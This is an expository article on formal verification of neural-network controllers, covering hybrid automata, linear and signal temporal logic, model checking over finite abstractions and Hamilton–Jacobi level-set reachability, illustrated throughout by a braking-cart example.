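# Formal verification of learned controllers: model checking, level sets and sampling-based planning with temporal goals

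## Learned controllers, hybrid systems and temporal logic

Formal verification of learned controllers is a field between control theory and computer science. It aims to prove mathematically that a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, meets a requirement when a neural network controls it. The requirement is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time, such as "the car never leaves its lane" or "the robot visits the charger before the kitchen". Some methods compute every state the system can reach, or a boundary it cannot cross. Others construct a motion that satisfies the formula from the outset. A third group uses simulation to search for failures or estimate how often they happen, but does not prove that the system meets the requirement.

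In this field, the work on logic is older than the work on neural networks. Computer scientists developed model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a model of a program or circuit, and used it on software for years. According to Montana (2019), in *Sampling-based algorithms for motion planning with temporal logic specifications*, robotics and control adopted it only in the preceding decade or so. Neural networks made verification more necessary. In reinforcement learning, a network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics as "none intrinsic". Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, point out that tight statistical bounds on a deep network's error over unseen inputs are hard to obtain,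 and they instead analyze one particular trained network.

### Plant, controller, closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, typically positions and speeds. The state and the control input u, such as a steering angle or a braking force, together determine how the plant will move next. In continuous time the plant follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u). In discrete time it follows a difference equation, which Schoellig and colleagues write as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where w represents disturbances such as wind. The controller, also called a policy, is a function π that maps sensor measurements to the input u.

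A learned controller is a function obtained by training, usually a feedforward network. Each hidden layer takes a vector z, computes Wz + b from a matrix of weights W and a vector of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. Common choices are the rectified linear unit max(0, z) and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training determines W and b. Verification starts after training, when all parameters are known and fixed, so the network is an ordinary (if very large) mathematical function.

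The closed loop is the plant and controller running together. The measurement determines the input, the input moves the plant, and the plant's new state determines the next measurement. Ivanov and colleagues separate two problems that are easy to confuse. The first, which concerns only the network, is whether its outputs stay within some set, given bounds on its inputs. The second, which concerns the whole loop, is whether the plant's state satisfies a property at every later time, given bounds on the starting state. Early verification tools for networks addressed the first problem, but solving it does not settle the second, as the braking cart example below will show.

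On real hardware, the controller is a computer program that runs at fixed intervals. At times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, the computer reads the sensors and evaluates the network, and the actuators hold the resulting input constant until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold. The plant moves without correction between readings. The loop therefore combines smooth motion with sudden changes of input, even when the plant's own equations contain no jumps.

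### Hybrid automata

A hybrid system is one with both kinds of change, and the standard mathematical description of it is the hybrid automaton. It consists of a set of real-valued variables, a set of permitted starting states, and the following parts:

- a finite set of modes, such as "heater on" and "heater off";
- for each mode a flow, the differential equation that the variables obey there;
- for each mode an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays in the mode;
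- for each switch between modes a guard, the condition under which the switch may occur;
- for each switch a reset, which gives the variables their new values (often the old ones).

Definitions vary in the details, as *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) notes. For instance, *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) merges guard and reset into a single "jump condition" that relates the values before a switch to the values after it.

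Henzinger's thermostat shows how the parts work together. The temperature x starts at 20 with the heater off, and the flow is x′ = −0.1x. The guard for switching on is x < 19, and the invariant of the off mode is x ≥ 18. The temperature reaches 19 after about 0.51 time units and 18 after about 1.05. The guard permits the heater to come on at any time between those moments, and the invariant forces it on at the second. One starting state therefore has infinitely many possible futures, and a proof has to cover all of them. A reset can also allow many outcomes. In Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track, x is the distance to a gate, and 100 metres past the gate x jumps from −100 to some value between 1900 and 4900, because the exact length of the track is unknown.

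A run of the automaton alternates between periods of continuous flow and instantaneous switches. Sample-and-hold control can be modelled in the same way by adding a clock c with c′ = 1, the invariant c ≤ Δ and the guard c = Δ. The reset sets c to zero and replaces u with the network's output at that instant.

### The braking cart

The braking cart is an example small enough to solve by hand. Its network has a single neuron, whose weights were set manually rather than learned.

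A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the closing speed v, and the controller chooses a braking level u between 0 and 1:

d′ = −v, v′ = −u.

Units are metres and seconds. The neuron has a threshold activation, so it outputs 1 if v − d ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The cart coasts until d ≤ v, when the wall is one second away at its current speed, and then brakes fully until it stops. It starts at d = 5 with a speed v₀ between 0.1 and 2.01. The requirement is "always d > 0".

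"Until it stops" needs some memory that the neuron lacks. For every starting speed below 2, v would drop below d again before the cart came to rest, and the neuron's output would return to zero. A latch holds the brake on, and with the latch the closed loop has two modes:

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast (initial: d = 5, 0.1 ≤ v ≤ 2.01) | d′ = −v, v′ = 0 | d ≥ v | to Brake when d ≤ v; no variable changes value |
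| Brake | d′ = −v; v′ = −1 while v > 0, v′ = 0 once v = 0 | v ≥ 0 | none |

The guard and invariant of the coasting mode overlap only at d = v, so the switch happens exactly there and each starting speed has only one possible trajectory, unlike in the thermostat. The second clause in the braking flow lets time continue after the cart stops. Without it, time could not pass beyond that point without violating the invariant v ≥ 0, and "always" would have no later times to range over. Henzinger calls an automaton nonzeno if it can never block time in this way, and remarks that only nonzeno designs can be realised.

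The exact solution takes a few lines. Coasting lasts (5 − v₀)/v₀ seconds and ends with d = v₀. After s further seconds of braking the speed is v₀ − s and the distance is v₀ − v₀s + s²/2. The cart stops at s = v₀, at a final distance of

v₀ − v₀²/2 = v₀(2 − v₀)/2.

Since d only shrinks while the cart moves, this final distance is also the smallest, and the requirement holds exactly when it is positive, which means v₀ < 2. The margin is 0.095 at v₀ = 0.1, rises to 0.5 at v₀ = 1, and falls back to 0.095 at v₀ = 1.9. At v₀ = 2 the cart comes to rest touching the wall, which violates d > 0, and every higher speed also fails. At v₀ = 2.01 the cart reaches the wall at about 0.14 metres per second. The equations don't include collisions, so in the model it continues to d ≈ −0.01. The failing speeds cover 0.01 of a range 1.91 wide, or one part in 191, so a handful of random test runs would very probably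 all pass.

The neuron satisfies "whenever d ≤ v, the output is full braking" for every input, and a tool that examined the network alone would confirm this. The failure comes from combining the rule with the plant, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed while the rule's trigger distance grows only in proportion to speed. Sample-and-hold would make the problem worse, because a braking delay of τ seconds lowers the failure threshold from 2 to 2(1 − τ), which is 1.8 for a delay of a tenth of a second.

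### Linear and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can formally express requirements such as "always d > 0". It starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the example of a robot on an office floor, with propositions such as *kitchen*, *charger* and *wifi* (the robot is within range of the router). The set of true propositions can change as the robot moves. The infinite sequence of these sets is the word that the motion produces, for example {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi} and so on.

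An LTL formula is either an atomic proposition or a combination of smaller formulas by "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) and "until" (U). Its truth at position i of a word follows from its parts:

- a proposition a holds at i if a belongs to the i-th set of the word;
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ if both do;
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1;
- φ₁ U φ₂ holds at i if φ₂ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ₁ holds at every position from i up to but excluding j.

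The other operators are shorthand. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for *true* U φ. "Always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means there is no later point at which φ fails. Implication (⇒) is defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way.

LTL orders events but has no clock, and its propositions are only true or false. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time intervals and works on real-valued signals. Its atoms are inequalities μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state x, and its until operator carries a time interval I. The formula φ₁ U_I φ₂ holds at time t if φ₂ holds at some time t″ in t + I and φ₁ holds at all times from t up to t″. F_I and G_I follow as before. STL has no "next" operator because continuous time has no next instant. The cart's "d > 0" is the negation of −d ≥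 0. Besides this true-or-false meaning, STL has a numerical one called robustness, which belongs with the search for counterexamples.

The table gives one pattern for each of four common kinds of requirement. The STL column applies them to the cart.

| Kind | LTL | STL, for the cart | In words, for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G a | G (d > 0) | it never touches the wall |
| Reaching | F a | F_[0,50] (v ≤ 0) | it stops within 50 seconds |
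| Ordering | ¬b U a | (v > 0) U_[0,50] (d ≤ v) | it does not stop before the wall is a second away |
| Response | G (a ⇒ F b) | G (d ≤ v ⇒ F_[0,3] (v ≤ 0)) | once the wall is a second away, it stops within 3 seconds |

The slowest cart needs 49.1 seconds to stop, so the reaching formula holds for every starting speed, as do the ordering and response formulas. A cart that starts at 2.01 hits the wall, which violates the safety formula, but it satisfies the others. Nested operators can express more detailed requirements. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give an example in which the absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6 and, after a trigger, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The requirement after the trigger is written G (trigger ⇒ F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1).

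Writing a formula that matches the intention is harder than it looks. The ordering pattern ¬b U a requires a to happen and forbids b before then, but it doesn't require b to happen. Montana's version of sequencing, F (a ∧ X F b), requires a and then b, but allows an extra b before a. Even specialists make mistakes. Tumova and colleagues write "avoid the epoxy floor" as ¬G *epoxy*, which by their own definitions requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some point. Keeping the robot off it at all times requires G ¬*epoxy*. A proof can't reveal this kind of error, because it concerns the formula as written.

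How a motion is converted into a word also matters. Tumova and colleagues mention the common practice of recording the true propositions every Δt seconds. If a robot crosses a corner of the epoxy between two recordings, the word will not contain *epoxy*. The choice of logic also affects whether verification and synthesis are decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always ends with the right answer. They generally are for LTL, where the problems are usually posed over finite graphs and games, but Tumova and colleagues note that they generally are not for STL.

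### What a finite trace can settle

Temporal logic formulas describe infinite behaviours, but every simulation and test drive ends. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) calls a finite word a bad prefix for a formula if every infinite word that begins with it violates the formula. A safety formula is one for which every violating word has a bad prefix, so a finite run is enough to show any violation. For example, a word violates G a if a fails at some position, and the word up to and including that position is a bad prefix. If the formula is "always d > 0", the run up to the moment the cart touches the wall is a bad prefix, whatever the cart does afterwards.

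Co-safety is the dual of safety. A formula is co-safe if every word that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning a finite prefix all of whose continuations satisfy the formula. F a is co-safe because once a has been visited, the formula holds whatever follows, and ¬b U a is also co-safe. Montana describes a fragment of LTL whose syntax guarantees co-safety. Its formulas apply negation only to atomic propositions and use only the temporal operators X, U and F. This fragment is useful for planning because a finite path can complete the task.

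The response requirement G (a ⇒ F b) is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, because any finite word can be continued so that the formula holds (with b forever) or fails (with a forever and never b). No finite record can therefore establish that an unbounded response requirement is satisfied or violated. If F_[0,3] replaces F, a missed deadline is a bad prefix, and the requirement becomes a safety property. Engineers who plan to test a system therefore have good reason to put time bounds in their formulas.

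The distinction affects proof methods too. To find a violation of a general LTL formula, a model checker has to look for a loop of states that the system can repeat for ever. For a safety formula, as Kupferman and Vardi explain, it can search for a bad prefix instead, a simpler task that returns a finite error trace to the user. (Both searches use automata built from the formula, which belong to model checking proper.)

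### Verification, falsification, synthesis

Verification checks whether all behaviours of a closed-loop model satisfy a given formula. Falsification searches for one behaviour that violates it. Synthesis starts without a finished controller or plan and searches for one that satisfies the formula.

For the cart, the verification answer is yes with starting speeds up to 1.99 and no with speeds up to 2.01. In the second case, a falsifier could report any starting speed from 2 upward as a counterexample. Synthesis shows that the neuron's rule causes the failure and that the plant allows a safe motion, since a cart that starts at 2.01 and brakes immediately stops after 2.02 metres, nearly 3 metres short of the wall.

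Planning algorithms can also serve as falsifiers, because falsifying a specification φ means constructing a behaviour that satisfies ¬φ, with the starting state and the disturbances as free choices. One violation refutes the claim that all behaviours satisfy φ, but a search that finds none leaves the question open unless it was exhaustive. Synthesis is harder when the environment can interfere, because a plan must then succeed against every disturbance, and the problem becomes a game between controller and environment.

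All of these answers are about a model. If the real cart's brakes deliver 0.9 where the equations assume 1, the proof for speeds up to 1.99 is still mathematically correct but no longer describes the cart.

### Soundness and over-approximation

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. It is complete if it proves safety whenever the model is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "cannot tell" is sound. It is often impossible for a method to be sound, complete and guaranteed to halt. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) treats a simple class of systems in which every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. Even for this class, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable. When their exact procedure does not terminate, Alur and colleagues compute upper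 approximations of the set of states.

Such an over-approximation contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. The method is sound because if the over-approximation contains no violation, the system has none either. A violation in the over-approximation may be a spurious counterexample, which is one the system cannot produce.

When carts that start between 1 and 1.5 begin braking, their distance and speed both lie between 1 and 1.5, and for each cart the two are equal. A method that keeps only the two ranges loses this equality, so it must allow for a cart at distance 1 with speed 1.5, whose final distance would be 1 − 1.125 = −0.125, a collision. No such cart exists, and the real margins are all at least 0.375. Splitting the range at 1.25 repairs the proof, because the worst combinations then leave margins of 0.219 and 0.125. Splitting becomes laborious near the true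 threshold of 2. A piece that starts at speed 2 − ε can extend only to about 2 − ε/2 before its worst combination hits the wall, so each new piece covers roughly half of the remaining gap, and no finite number of pieces reaches 2.

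## Model checking a finite abstraction of a continuous system

Splitting a range of states into pieces, as with the cart's speeds, also makes model checking possible. Model checkers work on finite graphs, while a plant with real-valued variables has infinitely many states. Making each piece a node and each possible move between pieces an edge produces a finite graph, called an abstraction of the plant, which an algorithm can check against any LTL formula. The answer is exact for the graph, but how much it establishes about the plant depends on how the graph was built.

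### Searching a graph for a violation

One node of the graph is the initial node, and each node is labeled with the set of atomic propositions that are true there. The labels along an infinite path from the initial node form a word, and the graph satisfies a formula φ if every such word does. Even a small graph can have infinitely many of these paths, so a checker cannot check them one by one. Instead, it searches for a single path whose word satisfies ¬φ.

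The search uses a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite words. It has an initial state, some accepting states, and a rule that gives zero or more possible next states for each state and set of propositions. The automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs over that word visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. According to Tumova and colleagues, the automaton's size is in general exponential in the length of the formula, but usually much smaller in practice.

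Take a robot that patrols a building until its battery runs low and then queues for a charging dock:

| Node | True propositions | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| patrol (initial) | none | return |
| return | *low* | queue |
| queue | *low* | return, dock |
| dock | *charge* | patrol |

The edge from queue back to return covers the case where the robot gives way to another one. The requirement is G (*low* ⇒ F *charge*). Its negation, F (*low* ∧ G ¬*charge*), means that at some point the battery is low and from then on the robot never charges.

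The automaton for the negated formula can be built with two states. In the initial state q₀, a run can stay in q₀ on any set of propositions, or move to the accepting state q₁ on a set that contains *low* but not *charge*. It then stays in q₁ on sets without *charge* and ends if *charge* occurs. The move to q₁ is optional because the word up to that point doesn't determine whether *charge* will occur later. A word satisfies the negated formula if a run can move to q₁ at some point and stay there forever.

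The checker now combines the graph with the automaton in a product automaton, whose nodes are pairs. There is an edge from (s, q) to (s′, q′) if the graph has an edge from s to s′ and the automaton can go from q to q′ on the propositions of s. Seven pairs are reachable:

| Product node | Next nodes |
|---|---|
| (patrol, q₀) | (return, q₀) |
| (return, q₀) | (queue, q₀), (queue, q₁) |
| (queue, q₀) | (return, q₀), (return, q₁), (dock, q₀), (dock, q₁) |
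| (dock, q₀) | (patrol, q₀) |
| (return, q₁) | (queue, q₁) |
| (queue, q₁) | (return, q₁), (dock, q₁) |
| (dock, q₁) | none |

In a finite graph, a run can visit q₁ infinitely often only if it can reach a cycle that contains q₁. Here (return, q₁) and (queue, q₁) form such a cycle, and the path (patrol, q₀), (return, q₀), (queue, q₁) leads to it. Dropping the automaton states gives the counterexample patrol, return, queue, return, queue, and so on forever, in which the robot keeps losing its place and never charges.

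If the designer removes the edge from queue to return, the pair (return, q₁) becomes unreachable and no remaining cycle contains q₁. Because the search is exhaustive, finding no such cycle proves that the graph meets the requirement.

A finite path followed by a repeating cycle is called a lasso. If the product has an accepting run at all, it has one in this form, so a search for lassos misses no violation. Depth-first search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which is at most the number of graph nodes and edges multiplied by the size of the automaton. (Planners build the same product from φ itself, since they want a path that satisfies the formula.)

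### From cells to edges

A finite abstraction divides the plant's state space into cells so that each proposition has the same truth value throughout a cell. It must have an edge from cell A to cell B whenever the plant can move from some state in A to some state in B. For a sampled controller, a move can be the motion over one sampling period. For hybrid automata, *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) defines a move as a stretch of continuous flow followed by a switch of mode.

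The definition permits extra edges that correspond to no real move, because a computer usually cannot represent the reachable states of a continuous system exactly. It does not permit missing edges, so every behaviour of the plant has a matching path in the graph, a relation known as simulation. The graph is therefore an over-approximation, and a proof for it also holds for the plant.

A violation in the graph may be spurious even if every edge corresponds to a real move. Suppose the graph has edges from A to B and from B to C. States arriving from A may all land in the left half of B, while only states in the right half can continue to C. The path A, B, C then exists in the graph but not in the plant.

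A bisimulation requires that if one state in a cell can move to another cell, every state in the first cell can move there too. Any path in the graph then corresponds to a real behaviour from any state in the path's first cell, and the graph and the plant satisfy the same LTL formulas. The usual way to look for a bisimulation is to split every cell in which only some states can reach a given neighbour, and repeat until no such cell is left.

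For many plants the splitting never stops. One example is the linear system x′ = 0.2x + y, y′ = −x + 0.2y, whose trajectories spiral outwards from the origin, with one proposition that is true on the x-axis between 0 and 4 and another that is true on the x-axis between −4 and 0. Each half turn multiplies the distance from the origin by e^(0.2π), about 1.87. A state at x = 3 next crosses the axis at −5.6, outside both segments. From x = 2 there is one more crossing inside a segment, at −3.7, and from x = 1 there are two, at −1.9 and 3.5. These three states need different cells because they make different numbers of later crossings inside the segments. That number grows without bound for states closer to the origin, so no finite number of cells is enough.

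Bhatia, Maly and colleagues (2011) observe in *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* that bisimilar abstractions are known only for very simple robot models with essentially linear dynamics. Linearity alone does not guarantee a bisimilar abstraction, as the spiral shows.

### Where the boundary of decidability lies

Timed automata are the best-known class with an exact finite abstraction. They are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks, which all run at rate 1. A switch can reset clocks to zero, and its guard can compare clocks with constants. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many regions. After scaling the constants to integers, they put two readings in the same region if they agree on each clock's integer part, on which clocks have a zero fractional part,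 and on the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock exceeds the largest constant it is compared with, its exact value no longer matters.

The integer parts of the clock readings determine which guards hold, and the order of the fractional parts determines which clock reaches its next integer first. The readings x = 0.3, y = 0.7 and x = 0.1, y = 0.2 share a region because y reaches 1 before x does in both. Two clocks whose largest constants are 2 and 1 have 28 regions: 6 points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas. For n clocks with largest constants c₁ to cₙ, Alur and Dill bound the number of regions by n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) ⋯ (2cₙ + 2), which is 192 in the two-clock case. Although this bound is loose, the actual number of regions also grows with n.

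Checking a timed automaton then means searching the graph of regions for an accepting cycle on which every clock is at some point zero or above its largest constant. Without this condition on the clocks, the search could accept a run that makes infinitely many switches in a finite time. Alur and Dill prove that the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

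*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extends decidability to initialised rectangular automata. "Rectangular" means that each variable's rate of change lies in a fixed interval in each mode, independently of the other variables. In the paper's example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. "Initialised" means that whenever a switch between modes changes a variable's rate interval, it also gives the variable a new value.

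The proof replaces each variable with two, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. Both change at constant rates within a mode, and rescaling them turns the system into a timed automaton. An automaton with n variables becomes one with 2n + 1 clocks, and deciding whether a given set of states can be reached remains in PSPACE.

Small relaxations of these conditions make reachability undecidable. Dropping the initialisation condition does so even for automata with only clocks and one stopwatch, a variable whose rate is either 0 or 1. Henzinger and colleagues prove this by using an automaton to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two unbounded whole-number counters. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind halts. In the typical construction, which uses a variable that can run at rates 2 and 1, a clock value of 2 · (1/2)ᵘ represents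 a counter at u. Adding one to the counter halves the clock value, and subtracting one doubles it. The automaton can perform both operations because the two-rate variable changes by the same amount in t seconds at rate 2 as in 2t seconds at rate 1. The machine halts exactly when the automaton can reach a particular mode, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide halting. Reachability remains undecidable even if the variables are bounded, because large counts correspond to tiny clock values.

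The braking cart breaks the conditions for decidability in three ways. Its distance changes at a rate that depends on another variable, its guard d ≤ v compares two variables, and the switch to braking changes the rate of v without resetting v. Undecidability applies to the class as a whole, however, and the cart was easy to solve by hand. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (2000) explains that exact finite abstractions require restrictions on either the continuous or the discrete dynamics. The plant under a learned controller usually meets neither kind of restriction, so in practice the abstraction is a simulation with some spurious paths.

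### The braking cart in cells

For the cart, the state that matters is the one at which braking begins. A grid of square cells loses the equality d = v that holds there, just as separate ranges did earlier. Let the cells include their edges. A cell of width h whose upper edge is w then contains the pair d = w − h, v = w, the shortest distance together with the highest speed. An abstraction that uses these ranges can rule out a collision from this cell only if

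(w − h) − w²/2 > 0.

With cells of width 0.5, the left side is −0.125 for speeds from 0 to 0.5, exactly 0 from 0.5 to 1, −0.125 from 1 to 1.5, and −0.5 from 1.5 to 2. No speed passes the check on this grid, because the cells include pairs, such as d = 1.5 and v = 2, that never occur.

Cells of width 0.1 do much better. The cell from 1.7 to 1.8 passes with a worst margin of 1.7 − 1.62 = 0.08, and all cells from 0.1 to 1.7 pass as well. The cell from 1.8 to 1.9 fails narrowly, with a worst margin of 1.8 − 1.805 = −0.005. With this grid, we can therefore verify starting speeds from 0.1 to 1.8 but not 1.9, which is also safe.

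Rearranging the inequality gives h < w − w²/2. The right side is the cart's true margin at speed w, so a cell must be narrower than that margin. At speed 1.99 the margin is 0.00995, so a uniform grid needs at least 190 cells along the diagonal to cover speeds from 0.1 to 1.99. Most of these cells are narrower than necessary, because slower carts in this range have larger margins.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

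Clarke and colleagues refine only where a counterexample shows a need. Their procedure starts with a coarse abstraction and a set of bad states, and repeats four steps:

1. Model-check the abstraction. If there is no path to a bad cell, stop: the system is safe.
2. Otherwise follow the path in the concrete system. Start with all real states in its first cell, compute their successors, keep those in the next cell on the path, and continue.
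3. If some states survive to the end, the counterexample is real, and the procedure stops.
4. If none survive, the counterexample is spurious. Split the cells along the path into the part that real states reached and the rest, and delete the edge at which the set became empty.

On the coarse grid, one abstract path starts with speeds between 1 and 1.5, passes through the braking cell where d and v both lie in that range, and ends at the wall. Tracing real carts along this path shows that they enter the braking cell only on the segment d = v, and that none of them hits the wall. The procedure splits the cell into this segment and the rest, then deletes the edge from the segment to the wall. This single round of refinement proves these speeds safe, because the new cell enforces d = v and the original square did not. For speeds between 1.5 and 2, the same steps return a real counterexample,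 since a cart that starts at exactly 2 touches the wall.

This quick success depends on exact successor sets. If a tool stores every set as a box, the smallest box around the diagonal segment is the original square, so the split has no effect and the tool has to cut the square into smaller squares. Clarke and colleagues point out that the procedure stays sound with over-approximated successors but may then report false violations. They also cannot guarantee that it terminates, because the concrete system has infinitely many states and there may be no finite abstraction that settles the question.

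### Adding the neural network

A neural network controller affects the edges of the graph. For each cell, the checker computes bounds on the network's output over all states in the cell. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), can provide these bounds. The checker then computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach in one sampling period from any state in the cell, under any input within the bounds. It adds an edge from the cell to every cell that this set overlaps. The network can be arbitrarily complicated as long as the bounds are valid.

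Suppose a computer samples the cart's neuron every half second, and the cart is still coasting in the cell where d and v both lie between 1.5 and 2. In this cell v − d ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the neuron may output 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the speed stays between 1.5 and 2, and the distance after half a second lies between 0.5 and 1.25. If it outputs 1, the speed falls to between 1 and 1.5, and the distance lies between 0.625 and 1.375. On the grid of width 0.5, these two sets together overlap four cells. The graph needs an edge to each of them, even though each real state has only one successor. Some of the extra behaviour comes from the uncertainty about the neuron's output, and the rest from the spread of states within the cell.

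The number of cells is the more serious obstacle. With 20 intervals per variable, two variables give 400 cells, six give 64 million, and twelve, the number needed to describe the position, orientation and velocities of a rigid aircraft, give about 4 × 10¹⁵. Refinement can leave large regions coarse, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this growth as intrinsic to finite abstractions and cites it as a reason to look for proof certificates, which are functions that establish a property without a graph.

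Some recent work instead restricts the system or the question. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to neural controllers that run for a fixed number of time steps. This method subdivides a problem when bounds on the whole are too loose to decide it. The resulting proof covers only those time steps, so it is weaker than a proof that a property always holds.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) requires a controller whose output is constant on each cell of a finite partition of its inputs. A checker can then look up the output for each cell instead of bounding a network's activations over a continuous region. The paper's example, the Differentiable Weightless Controller, can still be trained by gradient descent and has an exact representation as a Boolean circuit. If verification finds a failure, the paper's method, ReachECO, repairs the controller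 by patching a local part of that circuit.

Suppose a cart controller is constant on cells of width 0.5 and brakes only in cells where d ≤ v holds throughout. A cart with a speed between 1.5 and 2 then coasts until d = 1.5, which is too late for any speed above about 1.73. Such a repair can change the output from 0 to 1 in only the cell where both d and v lie between 1.5 and 2. These carts then brake at d = 2, which is safe for every speed from 1.5 up to, but not including, 2.

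## Level sets: computing the states from which failure follows

In a finite abstraction, the boundary between safe and unsafe states can only follow the edges of cells. Level-set methods also use a grid, but they store a numerical safety margin at each grid point. The boundary lies where the interpolated margin crosses zero, which can be between grid points. The margins satisfy a partial differential equation that a computer solves backward in time, starting from the failure states. The solution gives every state from which, in the worst case, failure follows within a given time.

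### A set as the region where a function is at most zero

A function l that gives each state a number represents the set F = {x : l(x) ≤ 0}. A common choice of l is the signed distance, which is the distance to F for states outside F and minus the distance to the edge of F for states inside it. For the braking cart, the failure set is d ≤ 0 and l = d. For a disc of radius 5 around the origin, l = √(x² + y²) − 5.

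If l₁ and l₂ represent two sets, min(l₁, l₂) represents their union and max(l₁, l₂) their intersection. A set represented this way can have dents, holes or several separate pieces, and the computer still stores one number per grid point. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, count this as an advantage over methods that represent every set as a polygon or an ellipsoid.

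### The value function and its equation

Let the plant follow x′ = f(x, u, w), where u is the control input and w a disturbance. A run that starts in state x at time t and ends at time T has the payoff

J = min l(x(s)) over all times s from t to T.

This is the smallest margin at any moment of the run, so J is positive exactly when the run never enters F. The control tries to make J large and the disturbance tries to make it small. The value function is the outcome when both play optimally:

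V(x, t) = max over u, min over w, of J.

The states with V(x, t) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. From these states the disturbance can force the plant into F by time T, whatever the control does.

The definition must also specify what each player knows. Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance react to the control's past and present inputs but not its future inputs. Knowing the present input gives it a slight advantage over a real disturbance. They choose this rule because it can make the computed unsafe set too large but never too small.

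The equation for V comes from looking a short time δ ahead. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin now or the smallest margin from time t + δ on, whichever is lower. Up to errors that vanish as δ shrinks,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over w, of V(x + δf, t + δ) }.

If V is smooth, V(x + δf, t + δ) is approximately V + δ(V_t + ∇V · f), where V_t is the derivative with respect to time and ∇V the vector of derivatives with respect to the state. Only the term ∇V · f depends on the inputs. Its best value for the control against the worst disturbance is the Hamiltonian

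H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

Subtracting V from both sides leaves min{ l − V, δ(V_t + H) } = 0. The factor δ is positive, so removing it doesn't change when the minimum is zero:

min{ V_t + H(x, ∇V), l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

At each state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If l − V = 0, the run is at its worst moment now. Otherwise the worst moment comes later, so V_t + H = 0 and V stays constant along the optimal run. The terminal condition holds because a run that starts at time T has only one margin.

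Mitchell and colleagues write the equation as V_t + min{0, H} = 0, which has the same solution when F doesn't move. If the game scored only the final state, a plant that entered F and left before time T would not count as a failure. In their proof, they therefore give the disturbance an extra input that can slow or stop the motion, so that it can hold a plant inside F until T. This input creates no false failures, because a slowed run visits only states that the original run also visits.

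If the cart can choose any braking between 0 and 1, H = −v·V_d + max(0, −V_v), where V_d and V_v are the derivatives of V with respect to distance and speed. The best strategy is to brake fully at once, which stops the cart at distance d − v²/2. If the cart has time to stop before T, V = d − v²/2 satisfies the equation. Its derivatives are V_t = 0, V_d = 1 and V_v = −v, so H = −v + v = 0, and l − V = v²/2 is never negative.

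### Why the solution has to be a viscosity solution

The derivation assumed that V is smooth, but even when l and f are smooth, V can have kinks where ∇V doesn't exist. Requiring the equation to hold only where V is smooth admits wrong solutions.

Take a particle on a line that wind can push at up to 1 metre per second in either direction. There is nothing to hit, so let l = 1 everywhere. The correct value is V = 1 at all times, and the Hamiltonian is H = −|V_x|. Now consider the function

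U(x, t) = 1 + min{ 0, |x| − (T − t) }.

U has the correct terminal value. For |x| < T − t its slope is 1 or −1, so U_t + H = 1 − 1 = 0, and elsewhere U equals 1. It therefore satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks. But once T − t reaches 1, U is zero or less near x = 0, so using it would mark states there as unsafe even though no failure exists.

A viscosity solution V must also pass a test at its kinks. Suppose a smooth function φ touches V at one point. If φ lies above V nearby, then min{ φ_t + H(x, ∇φ), l − V } must be at least zero at that point, and if φ lies below V nearby, it must be at most zero. Where V is smooth, φ has the same derivatives as V, so the two conditions together reduce to the original equation. The false solution fails the test at x = 0. The function φ = 1 − (T − t), which is constant in x, touches it from below there, with φ_t = 1 and H = 0, so the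 minimum is positive when it must be at most zero.

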